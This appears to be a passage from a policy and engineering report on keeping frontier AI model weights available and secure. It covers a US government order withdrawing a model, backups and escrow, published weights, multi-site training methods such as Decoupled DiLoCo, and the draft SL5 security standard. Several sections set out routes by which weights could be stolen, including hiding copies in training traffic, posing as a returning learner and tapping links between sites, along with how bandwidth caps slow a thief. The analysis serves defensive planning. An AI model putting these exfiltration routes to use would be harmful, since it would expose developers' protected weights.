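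The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Legal writers disagree about what that did. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as gone, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, likewise told ChinaTalk that the administration was not enforcing the earlier controls. Non-enforcement is probably the more exact description. The difference matters to developers because a later administration could start enforcing an existing rule much faster than it could write a new one. The administration also promised a replacement, but Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* found its form and timing unclear.

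A developer can now keep weights in most foreign countries without a special licence for weights, though the usual bans on supplying embargoed countries and foreign military users still apply. Encrypted backups have extra protection because, since 2016, the regulations have not counted storing unclassified technology abroad as an export if the owner encrypts it end to end and does not deliberately store it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Giving a foreign person the key can still count as an export.

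Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which can quickly impose a licence requirement on one company because it takes effect without public consultation. Mayer Brown considers two parts of the order unprecedented. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and it had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

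The government could reply that foreign rivals can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review doubts that this makes access an export. Engineers can also reverse-engineer a finished program into something like its source code, yet the regulations do not treat showing a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument, that some answers could themselves be controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. But that would justify blocking only those answers, and the order covered all of them.

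The law is clearer about the weights. According to both Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review, giving a foreign employee access to them probably counts as an export. This affects backups because engineers have to handle a model's weights to restore it. For two weeks in June, Anthropic could not lawfully have let its foreign engineers help restore either model after a fire.

### Outage or safeguard

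The order caused an outage for customers with no announced end. They could not have estimated its likelihood from Amazon's status history, and they could do nothing to shorten it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed danger threshold.

To a regulator, the same events show that a safeguard works. Within hours of the letter, a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people was unavailable everywhere. Most governments would want the power to withdraw a model this quickly if it turned out to help people make biological weapons. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Anthropic complained that the process was not fair and transparent, but it does not object to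 governments having this power. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued earlier that month that they should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks.

CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes officials as always caught between controlling too little and too much. Adam Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, but fears that the current president could use the power to reward friends and punish critics. He wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review. The administration had finished a "voluntary framework" for new models by August but had still not published it in October. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that this leaves developers unsure which models the framework covers and whether they may share models with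 foreign governments.

A developer could place a working model with an independent foreign partner, beyond its own power to switch off. This would protect customers from a vindictive official's unjustified order, but it would also keep a dangerous model online when an order to withdraw it was justified. A developer should therefore keep control over every copy that answers requests, and object to bad orders in court.

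Stored copies raise less of a conflict. An encrypted disk in a vault does not serve users, so keeping one abroad does not weaken a temporary withdrawal. Backups would matter if a government decided that a model was too dangerous to exist and ordered its destruction. Inspectors would then have to find every disk or every key, and each hidden backup would make it harder for them to be sure they had finished.

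### One owner for every copy

One company usually owns every copy of a private model, so its decisions and misfortunes affect them all. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of released models, but only for as long as the company exists. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe how it wants the model to behave, makes an exception for extreme cases such as a legal requirement. It also says that Anthropic will try to preserve the weights even after the company ends, but does not explain how.

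The promise removes one common reason for losing old models, that nobody sees a use for them and somebody wants the disk space. It did not oblige Anthropic to keep Fable available in June, so the company could obey the order without breaking the promise. If Anthropic went bankrupt, a court would probably treat the weights as property to sell to repay creditors. A buyer might value the newest model and delete the rest, and a voluntary public promise probably would not prevent that.

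The direct remedy is to put copies under different owners. Software companies have long deposited source code with an escrow agent, a third party that releases it to customers if the supplier fails. A developer could do the same with encrypted weights, giving the disk to one trustee and the key to another, to be combined only if the company ceased to exist. The developer would then have to vet two more organisations, and a thief could get the weights by stealing from both.

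If the trustees are in the developer's own country, its government can still order them to destroy the copy or hand it over. If they are abroad, the weights might survive such an order, even when the government has good reason to destroy the model.

### Published weights

A developer that publishes its weights gives up the choice to withdraw them, because no company or government has a list of all the copies. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) writes that developers lose control once the weights are out. This happened to Meta in 2023, when it offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted them on a file-sharing network, and Meta's takedown requests did not stop them from spreading.

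Publishing a model's weights gives strong protection against almost every hazard that threatens a private model. Copies of the weights are unaffected by the maker's bankruptcy, a fire, a closed cloud account or an order to the maker. US export regulations also generally exempt published software. An order like June's would not have interrupted a hospital running a published model on its own machines.

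Published models also limit what such an order can achieve. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai released capable models with public weights at about the time of the ban. It also cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos, in three. Ten attempts per model are too few to show which is better. Transformer concludes that an export control can gain some time. That seems right for a model with a real lead, but withdrawing Fable could not remove access to the skill described in Amazon's report if Kimi K2.7 already had it.

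But nobody has promised to keep the published copies. Popular models will probably survive for decades, but an obscure version could vanish when its main hosting site closes. Developers also tend to publish only the finished weights, without the optimizer state or the training set, so nobody else can resume the original run.

Publishing the weights of the most capable models would end their secrecy entirely. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights to protect its customers from another order, it would also have published the model underlying Mythos. The classifiers that screen Fable's requests are separate programs, and anyone running the weights could leave them out.

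## Training one model at several sites: Microsoft's Fairwater and Google's Decoupled DiLoCo

Published weights are very unlikely to be lost, but a model still in training depends on the machines that train it. A spare campus costs too much to leave idle, so a developer that wants to guard against losing a campus has to train at several at once. Microsoft and Google both connect distant sites to train single models. Whether this makes a training run safer depends on what the remaining sites do when one stops.

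### Microsoft's two Fairwater campuses

Fairwater is Microsoft's family of data centres built for AI. The first two are in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and near Atlanta, Georgia, about 1,050 km apart in a straight line. That is about five times the German distance for backup sites. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a dedicated fibre network links them so they can work on a single training job, and more sites will join later.

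Microsoft announced the link in November 2025, a month after the Atlanta campus opened. It did not finish its first data centre in Mount Pleasant until June 2026 and expects to open the second in 2028, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). The earliest joint runs could therefore use only part of the planned capacity. Microsoft's November announcement did not name a model trained at both sites.

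Microsoft said it had to spread the work to a second campus because no single place offered enough land and power. The campus was not meant as a backup. *PowerScale* (Mehboob and Zink, 2026) describes the same pressure across the United States, where more than 2,300 gigawatts of power plants and storage are waiting for a grid connection and the median project waits about five years.

In the kind of training Microsoft describes, called synchronous data-parallel training, each chip processes its own slice of the data, shares its results with all the others, and updates the model at the same time as they do. One slow or broken part therefore delays the whole job. Mehboob and Zink estimate that chips waiting for the others still draw 25% to 35% of their peak power.

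The volume of data is a harder problem than the distance between sites. A signal and its reply take about 10 milliseconds over 1,050 km of fibre, which hardly matters if a training step lasts 10 seconds. But for a model with a trillion parameters, each site would have to send the other about 2 terabytes of corrections per step, which requires 1.6 terabits per second in each direction to finish within 10 seconds. That is sixteen times the capacity of the 100-gigabit link that could carry a whole checkpoint in 19 minutes.

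### A campus without generators

The Atlanta campus has no on-site generators or uninterruptible power supplies for its AI chips, and each machine has one power feed instead of two. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* says the company chose the location for its reliable grid supply, which it calls "capable of achieving 4×9 availability at 3×9 cost". This means the chips should have power 99.99% of the time for the price of a site with 99.9% availability.

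The 99.99% figure describes the design, and Microsoft has not published a record of actual interruptions. At that level, a site would be without power for about 53 minutes a year. Confirming so small a figure would take many years of operation, because a single bad storm could cause as much downtime as the design allows in a decade.

Leaving out the generators makes financial sense. Epoch AI estimates that the four buildings cost $24.1 billion, or about $550,000 an hour when spread over five years. If grid power were available only 99.9% of the time, the campus would be idle for almost nine hours a year, which would cost about $5 million. At $1 million per megawatt, generators for 636 megawatts of equipment would cost over $600 million. Even if lost work made each outage ten times as expensive, the generators would not pay for themselves in five years.

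The availability percentage measures the time without power but not the work lost. Suppose a run saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and takes 10 minutes to restart. Each power cut would then delay the run by an average of 25 minutes plus the length of the cut. One 53-minute cut would delay it by less than an hour and a half, while 53 one-minute cuts would delay it by about 23 hours, although availability would be 99.99% in both cases. Batteries that last a few minutes would prevent nearly all of the delay from the one-minute cuts. Microsoft has installed some energy storage in Atlanta, which it says is for smoothing the swings in demand that large training jobs cause. It does not say whether the storage can keep the chips running through a short power cut.

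Both campuses draw on the Eastern Interconnection, the synchronised grid that serves North America from the Atlantic to the Great Plains, except for Quebec and most of Texas. Their power supplies are therefore not fully independent, since cities on one grid can lose power together, as they did in the Iberian blackout. But the dependence is probably weak. The largest blackout on this grid, in August 2003, cut off about 50 million people, while Wisconsin and Georgia kept power.

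A joint training job also links the two sites' power demand. If Atlanta lost power, the chips in Wisconsin would finish their step and then wait, so a second large load would drop off the same grid within seconds. Because the two campuses share an architecture, any defect in that design would be present at both.

### When a job needs both sites

A job that needs both sites is less reliable than a job at either one alone. If each site is up 99.99% of the time and they fail independently, both are up together 99.98% of the time, and the yearly downtime doubles to about 105 minutes. If either site can continue alone, the job stops only when both are down:

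| Arrangement | Yearly downtime if each site is up 99.9% | Yearly downtime if each site is up 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 8.8 hours | 53 minutes |
| Two sites, both required | 17.5 hours | 105 minutes |
| Two sites, either sufficient | 32 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

Adding sites makes the second arrangement worse. Eight sites that all had to be up, each with 99.99% availability, would lose seven hours a year. The downtime in the last row would rise sharply if the sites shared causes of failure. If 1% of each site's downtime came from a failure that hit both, such as an outage of the common grid, the 0.3 seconds would become about 32.

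The same choice arises between chips in one room. In *FAILBENCH*, Aljbab and Barrak (2026) crashed one worker at a time in eight training setups on a small cluster of eight processors. Six setups stopped completely. The two that continued were an asynchronous design, in which a central server applies each worker's update without waiting for the others, and a "gossip" design, in which workers average their models with their neighbours. After losing a worker, the gossip design processed 17.9% more data per second, but the model did not learn measurably faster, so speed alone is a poor measure of how well a run survives a failure.

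For a long outage, the "both required" rule is less severe than it appears in the table, because the team can change the software that imposes it. If a 90-day run on two equal campuses permanently loses one on day 45, the team can reload the latest checkpoint at the other and finish at half speed around day 135. A run that could continue by itself would save only the hours or days spent on the restart. This assumes that the developer copied the checkpoint and training data to the remaining campus before the outage.

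It also assumes that the whole model fits at one site. Mehboob and Zink write that Microsoft's network splits the model between sites, in which case neither site would hold all of it. Microsoft's own description, in which each chip processes a slice of the data, is more consistent with a full copy at each campus. Either way, one campus should have enough memory for the whole model. Microsoft wants to train models with hundreds of trillions of parameters, and at 14 bytes per parameter, a model with 100 trillion needs 1,400 terabytes. About 100 of the Atlanta racks together have that much memory, and they draw about 14 megawatts, a small part of the campus's power.

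### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

Google's method is meant to keep a training run going through failures without a restart. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (April 2026), Douillard, Rush and colleagues argue that ordinary training prioritizes consistency, since every chip must hold the same version of the model at every step, and that very large runs should prioritize availability.

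The method builds on DiLoCo, which Google introduced in 2023 to reduce traffic between sites. DiLoCo divides the machines into groups called learners, each with a full copy of the model and its own share of the data. Each learner takes H ordinary training steps by itself. The system then measures how far the learners have moved, on average, since they last agreed:

Δ⁽ᵗ⁾ = (1/M) Σₘ (θₘ⁽ᵗ⁻ᴴ⁾ − θₘ⁽ᵗ⁾)

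M is the number of learners, θₘ⁽ᵗ⁾ is learner m's weights at step t, and Δ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the outer gradient. If two learners start with a weight at 1.00 and end with it at 0.90 and 0.94, the weight has fallen by 0.10 and 0.06, so the outer gradient is the average, 0.08. Subtracting that from 1.00 gives 0.92, the plain average of the two final weights. DiLoCo instead passes the outer gradient to a second optimizer, which also accounts for the direction of earlier rounds. Douillard and colleagues report that this gives much better models than plain averaging.

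The learners exchange weights once every H steps instead of every step, which reduces total traffic by a factor of H. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, splits the model into fragments and sends them one at a time, so the traffic doesn't come in bursts. But in both versions the learners wait for one another, and one failure can stop them all.

Decoupled DiLoCo removes that wait with a central program, the synchronizer. In Google's tests it worked with 24 fragments and covered the whole model once every 24 steps:

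1. Each learner trains continuously. After every step it tells the synchronizer how many steps it has taken, and how many tokens (small pieces of text or image) it has processed, since it last received each fragment.
2. The synchronizer takes the next fragment and waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. In most tests the quorum was one.
3. If there is time to spare, it waits a little longer so that more learners can take part. This extra wait is the grace window.
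4. It fetches the fragment from the learners that reported, works out the outer gradient, and updates the shared version. Any learner that is missing or late simply doesn't count in this round.
5. It sends the new fragment to all the learners. They have kept training in the meantime, and each replaces its own copy when the new one arrives.

The grace window uses only time that would otherwise be unused. Google allowed two training steps for each exchange. If a step takes 10 seconds, reaching the quorum takes 3 seconds and the transfer takes 9, the synchronizer can wait during part of the remaining 8 seconds.

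In a test that mixed fast and slow chips, the machines did useful work only 84% of the time when the synchronizer had to wait for all eight learners. A quorum of one raised this to 100%, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7, because the synchronizer often merged only one learner's work. Adding the short grace window kept the machines fully busy and brought the score back up to 37.0.

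The synchronizer also gives less weight to learners that have done less work. It weights each learner by the number of tokens it has processed multiplied by its tokens per step, so a learner that loses half its chips and processes half as many tokens in the same number of steps gets a quarter of the usual weight.

Merging many learners also shrinks the update, because their outer gradients point in almost unrelated directions and partly cancel when averaged. With eight learners, the average is only about 35% as long as each individual gradient. For most of the model, Google's team averages the lengths and directions separately, which keeps the update about the same size regardless of the number of learners. This clearly improved the model with 16 learners.

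A learner that stops briefly can continue with slightly old weights and catch up as new fragments arrive. After a longer absence, it connects to the synchronizer, notes the time stamp on the next fragment, and requests a full copy of the weights and optimizer data from a healthy learner. That learner sends the copy once it has received the same time stamp. The returning learner stores the updates that arrive during the transfer and applies them afterwards.

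Google limits this transfer to 24 steps so the copy doesn't get too old. For a model with a trillion parameters and 10-second steps, that means moving about 14 terabytes in four minutes, or roughly 470 gigabits per second. A slower link would hold up the rest of the run, so a rebuilt campus may need a much faster connection to rejoin a run than to take part in one.

### Results with simulated failures

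Google tested the method by simulating far more chips than it used. The time between failures in a cluster follows a simple rule:

cluster time between failures = chip time between interruptions ÷ number of chips

Douillard and colleagues assumed that each chip fails once a year on average. At that rate, a chip would fail every three and a half minutes in a system of 150,000 chips and every 26 seconds in one of 1.2 million.

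They compared their method with elastic data-parallel training, which can drop a broken block of chips and continue, but has to pause the whole cluster while it rearranges itself. This is the goodput (the useful share of computing time) they calculated:

| Method | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data-parallel | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
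| Elastic data-parallel | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled, 2 learners | 94% | 80% | 70% | 54% |
| Decoupled, 8 learners | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled, 16 learners | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

At 1.2 million chips, work that would take 90 days without failures takes about 102 days with eight learners and 155 days with elastic training. In the table, eight learners on 1.2 million chips have the same goodput as one group on 150,000, because a failure interrupts only an eighth of the machines.

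Google's simulation assumes a much higher failure rate than Meta had in its Llama 3 run, which used 16,384 chips and averaged one interruption per chip every 5.2 years. At Meta's rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 230,000 do in the simulation. Elastic training would then have a goodput between 80% and 88%, and training with eight learners would have one between 96% and 98%. The advantage of eight learners is still worth having, but it is closer to 10 or 15 percentage points than to 30.

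Decoupled DiLoCo and elastic training produced about equally good models. Google trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens and imposed the simulated failures on the real training run. At 1.2 million simulated chips, the Decoupled DiLoCo model averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests, against 69.7 and 59.4 with elastic training. The results were more uneven after further training to make the models follow instructions. The Decoupled DiLoCo model scored lower than the ordinary one on a knowledge test (18.3 against 21.4) but higher on a mathematics test (28.7 against 23.8). Because the differences go in both directions, they look more like chance than a consistent weakness.

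The largest model in the main quality comparisons had 9 billion parameters, less than 1% of the trillion realistic for a frontier model. The method did slightly worse than ordinary training on small amounts of data but caught up on larger amounts. That is some reason to expect it to work at larger scale, though nobody outside a frontier company could easily check whether it does.

### What happens if a whole site is lost

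The simulator generates each chip's failures independently, so β is zero in the beta-factor model. Each failure temporarily removes only the block of chips around it. The simulated failures therefore don't resemble a fire or a drone strike.

Another experiment comes closer to simulating the loss of a site. Google's team tested whether a run could borrow spare machines at night by starting with four learners, then repeatedly raising the number to as many as 16 and lowering it again. A drop from 16 to 4 removes three-quarters of the capacity at once. The finished models were as good as those from runs with a constant four learners. The removals were planned, but the results suggest that the training method itself would tolerate losing a site.

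The synchronizer is a greater concern. It runs on ordinary processors, not AI chips, and Google's team considers those processors very stable. The paper does not give their location or simulate their loss. If they were all at one site, the run would depend on that site no matter how many learners it had elsewhere. At 99.99% availability, that site alone would again cause 53 minutes of downtime a year.

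The learners do not wait for the synchronizer, so they could keep training for a time if it failed. But their copies of the model would drift apart, and the longer the outage lasted, the harder the copies would be to merge. Placing one part of the synchronizer at each learner's site would not help, because the synchronizer needs all its parts to update a fragment. A standby synchronizer at another site would work better. It would hold the shared weights and the second optimizer's data, perhaps 8 terabytes for a trillion parameters. It would need no AI chips, so it would cost very little compared with a campus.

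The run also saves checkpoints, which Google's team keeps as a fallback for failures too severe for the method to handle. The learners are at different steps, so copies taken at arbitrary moments might be inconsistent with each other. To avoid this, the synchronizer saves its own state and attaches a marker to its next messages. Each learner saves its state when it receives the marker, then sends the marker back. The synchronizer also stores any updates still in transit and leaves out learners that have failed. Every machine writes to its own directory, so a developer that wants to survive the loss of a site can't keep all the directories at that site.

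Which learners take part in each update depends on network delays and breakdowns, so repeating a run with the same code and data produces a different model. Google's system can record the order of events in a small file the team calls a tape, and replaying it gives exactly the same weights. The tape also needs protecting, because a developer that lost a model and its checkpoints could recreate the model only if the tape survived, and would have to pay for the whole run again.

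Decoupled DiLoCo protects against learners that stop, but it doesn't protect against learners that send bad weights, because the quorum counts reports without checking the weights behind them. If a faulty chip or a saboteur damaged one learner's copy, the synchronizer could mix the damage into the shared model within 24 steps and send it to every site. The only remedy would be to restore a checkpoint saved before the damage.

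### Google's run across four parts of the United States

Google's team describes one real long-distance run in an appendix. They trained a 12-billion-parameter model using eight learners: one in the Midwest, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and three in the West. The run was about as fast as the same method with all the learners in one data centre. Ordinary data-parallel training over the same distances was more than ten times slower.

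Douillard and colleagues call the second comparison somewhat contrived because they had not reserved extra network capacity, which any large company would do for an important run. The first comparison is more useful because it shows that distance barely slowed the method, even on an ordinary connection.

The run's layout can be used to estimate how much losing a site would slow training, although the run did not test this. If the learners were equal in size, losing the one in the Midwest would make the remaining work take 14% longer, and losing all three in the West would make it take 60% longer. A developer that wants to limit the damage from any one disaster should therefore divide its learners evenly between regions, although land and power may not allow it.

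Google's team also calculated how fast the links between eight data centres would have to be for the chips to spend 90% of their time computing. The table shows their figures for a model with 5 billion parameters and 5-second steps. The last column assumes the requirement grows in proportion to model size.

| Method | 5 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 37 gigabits per second | 7,400 gigabits per second |
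| Decoupled DiLoCo | 0.59 | 118 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, compressed updates | 0.15 | 30 |

The compressed version sends each number in 4 bits instead of 16, which raised the model's error on Google's measure by only 0.09%. Using 2 bits raised it by 32%. These figures help explain why Microsoft needed a dedicated network for synchronous training. Google's method might need only a link that a medium-sized company could rent.

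Google already trains its largest models across several campuses and metropolitan areas, according to Mehboob and Zink. It has not said whether it trained any of its released models with Decoupled DiLoCo.

### Three supercomputers on two continents

A smaller public experiment did lose whole sites. Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, trained one model on Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in Tennessee, which are up to 7,400 km apart. Researchers get time on each machine separately, in jobs that end after a day or so, and can't choose when the jobs start, so it is normal for a site to drop out.

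Their system uses DiLoCo with 100 local steps per round and accepts any number of sites, including none. In one run, LUMI and Frontier trained together and then dropped out, and Snellius continued alone. In a run of almost 24 hours, sites left four times without stopping the training.

The system also keeps a lost site from taking its unread training data out of the run, as would happen if each site had a fixed third of the data. A coordinating program lends small blocks of data to each site and takes them back if the site stops sending signals. Frontier's first job held nine blocks when it died. The coordinator gave five of them to LUMI and the other four to Frontier after Frontier restarted. Over the whole run, the coordinator took back 1.2% of the blocks it had lent, and every completed block was used exactly once. Decoupled DiLoCo gives each learner its own share of the data, so a developer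 that permanently lost a site would need a way to reassign the data that site had not yet read.

The model itself was worse than one trained on Snellius alone with the same amount of data and number of steps. Palanciyan and colleagues measured a perplexity of 34.7, against 28.2 for the Snellius model (lower perplexity means a model predicts text better). A run on just LUMI and Snellius scored 37.5 and took almost 20 hours, more than three times as long as the run on Snellius alone, which took less than six.

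Much of that delay came from uneven hardware. In one test, the faster site finished early and was idle 75% of the time. Giving it more data per step cut its idle time to 8%. Exchanging and saving the weights added about 110 seconds to each round, regardless of the round's length. That was 32% of the time with 100 steps per round and about 6% with 1,000. Longer rounds save time, but they let the sites' models diverge more.

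Palanciyan and colleagues conclude that training across sites is "operational rather than competitive" for now. Google's results look much better, but the two experiments differ in several ways. The supercomputer model had only 0.6 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 billion tokens, and Google found that its own method performed worst with small amounts of data. Google's learners exchanged a fragment at every step, over a network run by one company, and used chips that Google designed. A team can probably train across distant sites without harming the model, but only if it has good control over its machines and network.

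The three-site system also relied on a single virtual machine to coordinate the data and the weights. The machine was probably in or near the Netherlands, given its 3-millisecond connection to Snellius. Its failure could have stopped work in Finland and Tennessee as well.

### Runs small enough to move

Some developers don't need several sites. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) further trained an open model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, for legal, tax and news work. They never had more than 368 Nvidia B200 chips. The final run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000, and the resulting model's average score on their own tests came close to that of Claude Opus 4.8.

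That many chips would fill just over five of the racks at Microsoft's Atlanta campus and draw about 0.7 megawatts. At Epoch AI's typical cost per gigawatt, a complete duplicate in another city would cost about $31 million. A team of this size might also be able to rent replacements after a fire, since it would need only a few racks. It still starts from a model that someone else trained in a much larger run, but those weights are public and hard to lose.

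### More sites with usable weights

Each learner holds a complete, usable copy of the model, so training across four regions gives a developer four copies of its unfinished weights, each at most a few minutes out of date. This protects the weights from loss better than sending a checkpoint to a distant vault once an hour.

Keeping several copies is much worse for secrecy, because a thief needs only one of them. The recovery procedure adds another risk. A healthy learner sends the full weights and optimizer data to any machine that the system accepts as a returning learner, so an intruder who could pass for one would not have to break into a site.

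The links between sites carry the weights too. Google's synchronizer sends out one fragment per step, so with 10-second steps the whole model crosses the network every four minutes. Someone who tapped the cable and could read the traffic would soon have a copy of the model that probably worked. Encryption should prevent this unless someone steals the keys from the machines at either end.

A security team could normally look for theft by watching for unusually large transfers out of a site. That is harder when training sends out terabytes every few minutes, because a thief could try to hide a copy of the weights among those transfers. The draft SL5 standard would limit links between sites for protected weights, which conflicts with training one model in several places.

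## The draft SL5 standard, which keeps weights at few sites

Advice on keeping weights secret has favoured few copies from the start. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the American research institute RAND (2024), describes five levels of protection, the highest of which is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND recommends keeping every copy on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access from the second level up. A thief needs only one copy, so a forgotten copy on a researcher's server can undo the protection of the others.

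At RAND's third level, developers should keep weights in a small number of centrally managed locations. Training, research and customer service may each have a copy, but researchers can't make more. Each new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive, and at most 20 people should be able to make one. RAND sets no maximum number of sites, so a developer can still approve a distant backup.

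The fifth level is much stricter. Every copy stays on a completely isolated network, except for copies in sealed devices that can run the model but cannot output the weights. Nobody may keep a backup method for recovering a lost key, so losing the key means losing the data. Staff may not break a security rule even to repair a system that is down. RAND addressed theft and left availability out of scope, so it did not weigh these rules against the risk of losing every copy. It also judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach the fifth level.

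### One facility for each enclave

The SL5 Task Force, a project of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, was founded in March 2025 and wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its participants include AI companies, chip makers, data-centre operators and government, according to its own *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft of the standard, version 0.1, as *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. They thank security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, but say the acknowledgement does not imply endorsement.

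The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. It protects "covered models", which each company designates. The main case it considers is a company whose models can almost do AI research unaided. Such a company would earn more from using its models internally than from selling access to them, so it could accept a network with no connection to the outside world.

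That network may link several sites through encrypted connections. Each passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, so a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic. Researchers work and AI models run experiments on this wider network, but the covered weights are somewhere more isolated.

Those weights stay in Weight Enclaves, isolated networks for the machines that train, run or study the models. Only code that the company has tested and signed may run there. Each enclave must fit within one facility. A company may have several enclaves in different places but may not connect them directly over a network. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and anything too large for that limit must travel on encrypted physical media, such as disks.

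A second enclave is therefore allowed, but it is expensive. It must be built to rules based on the US government's requirements for rooms that hold secret intelligence, usually without windows, with shielding against radio leaks and double-door entrances that admit only authorised people. Only staff with the highest of five internal clearances may enter without an escort, and they must always enter in pairs. A backup enclave could be a single room of storage servers, but it would need its own vetted staff.

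### How a bandwidth cap slows a thief

The cap on outgoing data is meant to work even if nobody notices the theft. Copying time is the file size divided by the permitted rate, so a slow enough connection makes theft take years. Thiergart and colleagues have not chosen a rate, but RAND gives two that can serve as examples. At its fourth security level, all connections together might carry no more than 5% of the size of the weights in a year. At its fifth, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network, apart from weights in sealed devices.

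For a model with a trillion parameters, whose weights take up 2 terabytes, the first limit is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25 kilobits per second. The second is about 150 kilobits per second. The table shows how long a thief would need if nothing else used the connection:

| What the thief copies | Size | At 5% of the weights a year | At 50 GB a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training checkpoint | 14 TB | 140 years | 23 years |
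| Full weights | 2 TB | 20 years | 3 years 4 months |
| Weights reduced to 4 bits each | 0.5 TB | 5 years | 10 months |
| A quarter of the reduced weights | 0.125 TB | 15 months | 10 to 11 weeks |

The last two rows matter because a thief may not need all of the weight data. RAND notes that models still work fairly well with each weight rounded to 4 bits instead of 16. Many models are divided into specialised parts, and a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises developers to set the cap as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size.

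The monthly limit is also fixed in gigabytes, so it protects large models better than small ones. It allows 600 gigabytes a year, which is 30% of a 2-terabyte model but 5% of a 12-terabyte one. RAND acknowledges that this approach would stop working if models with dangerous abilities became much smaller.

The cap also slows legitimate work. At 25 kilobits per second, an enclave can send out roughly 800 tokens of uncompressed text a second. That supports about 16 copies of a model, each writing 50 tokens a second, but a company automating its research would want thousands. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or sending out only summaries and experiment plans. Compression would also help, but probably by less than a factor of ten.

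RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. The calculation suggests that both groups could be right about different uses. A cap of this size barely affects a vault that almost never sends anything out, but it seriously restricts an enclave where AI researchers work.

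### Carrying weights between sites

The physical-media rule is a minor obstacle to backing up finished weights, because staff encrypt the file, carry it to the second site once, and never need to update it.

OpenAI has already placed a model on an isolated government machine. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*, OpenAI announced a plan to run one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at three national laboratories. Venado moved to a classified network in 2025, and in August of that year Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that the machine was running OpenAI's o3. Classified networks are separate from the internet, so staff probably carried the weights in on physical media, although a one-way connection could also have delivered them.

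Backing up checkpoints requires repeated trips. Suppose a developer trains at one site and sends a 14-terabyte checkpoint every day to a second site 1,050 km away, the distance between Microsoft's two Fairwater campuses. If the drive takes 12 hours, the van moves data at an average of 2.6 gigabits per second, about 100,000 times the rate the stricter cap allows. A fire just before a delivery would destroy 36 hours of training, compared with 49 minutes in the earlier example of a backup sent over a 100-gigabit link. In a 90-day run, that would be a minor setback and far better than restarting.

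The disk could be stolen on each trip because it leaves the guarded building, so the key should travel separately or already be at the destination. A developer could also send a disk once a week and accept losing up to seven and a half days' work.

Training one model at several sites is much harder under these rules. By Google's figures, the lowest-bandwidth version of Decoupled DiLoCo would need about 30 gigabits per second between sites for a trillion-parameter model, more than a million times the stricter cap. A link that fast could also carry the full weights in about nine minutes. Thiergart and colleagues accept that geographically distributed training "may prove infeasible under this constraint".

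They offer one idea, which they call speculative. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from the results, and separate sites might practise for a day before exchanging their corrections on disks. The 2 terabytes of corrections would fit on one disk, but the delay is a harder problem. With 10-second steps, each site would take 8,640 steps between exchanges, whereas Google's method covered the whole model every 24 steps. The corrections would also arrive half a day old. Some kinds of practice may work despite these delays, but nobody has shown this for a frontier model.

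The Task Force lists this as an open question. The rule might change if someone shows that a long-distance link would withstand a state attacker. The direct risk is that an attacker taps the cable and can break or bypass both encryption devices. If the rule stays, a developer can keep a second enclave ready to resume a run from the previous day's checkpoint, but cannot have two enclaves working closely together on the same run.

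### Availability without contingency planning

Thiergart and colleagues name the confidentiality, integrity and availability of covered models as their objectives. But their 43 controls come from only ten of the twenty families in NIST's catalogue, and they leave out the contingency planning family, which covers backups, alternate storage sites, standby machines and recovery. A developer could therefore follow every control in the draft and still have only one copy of its weights.

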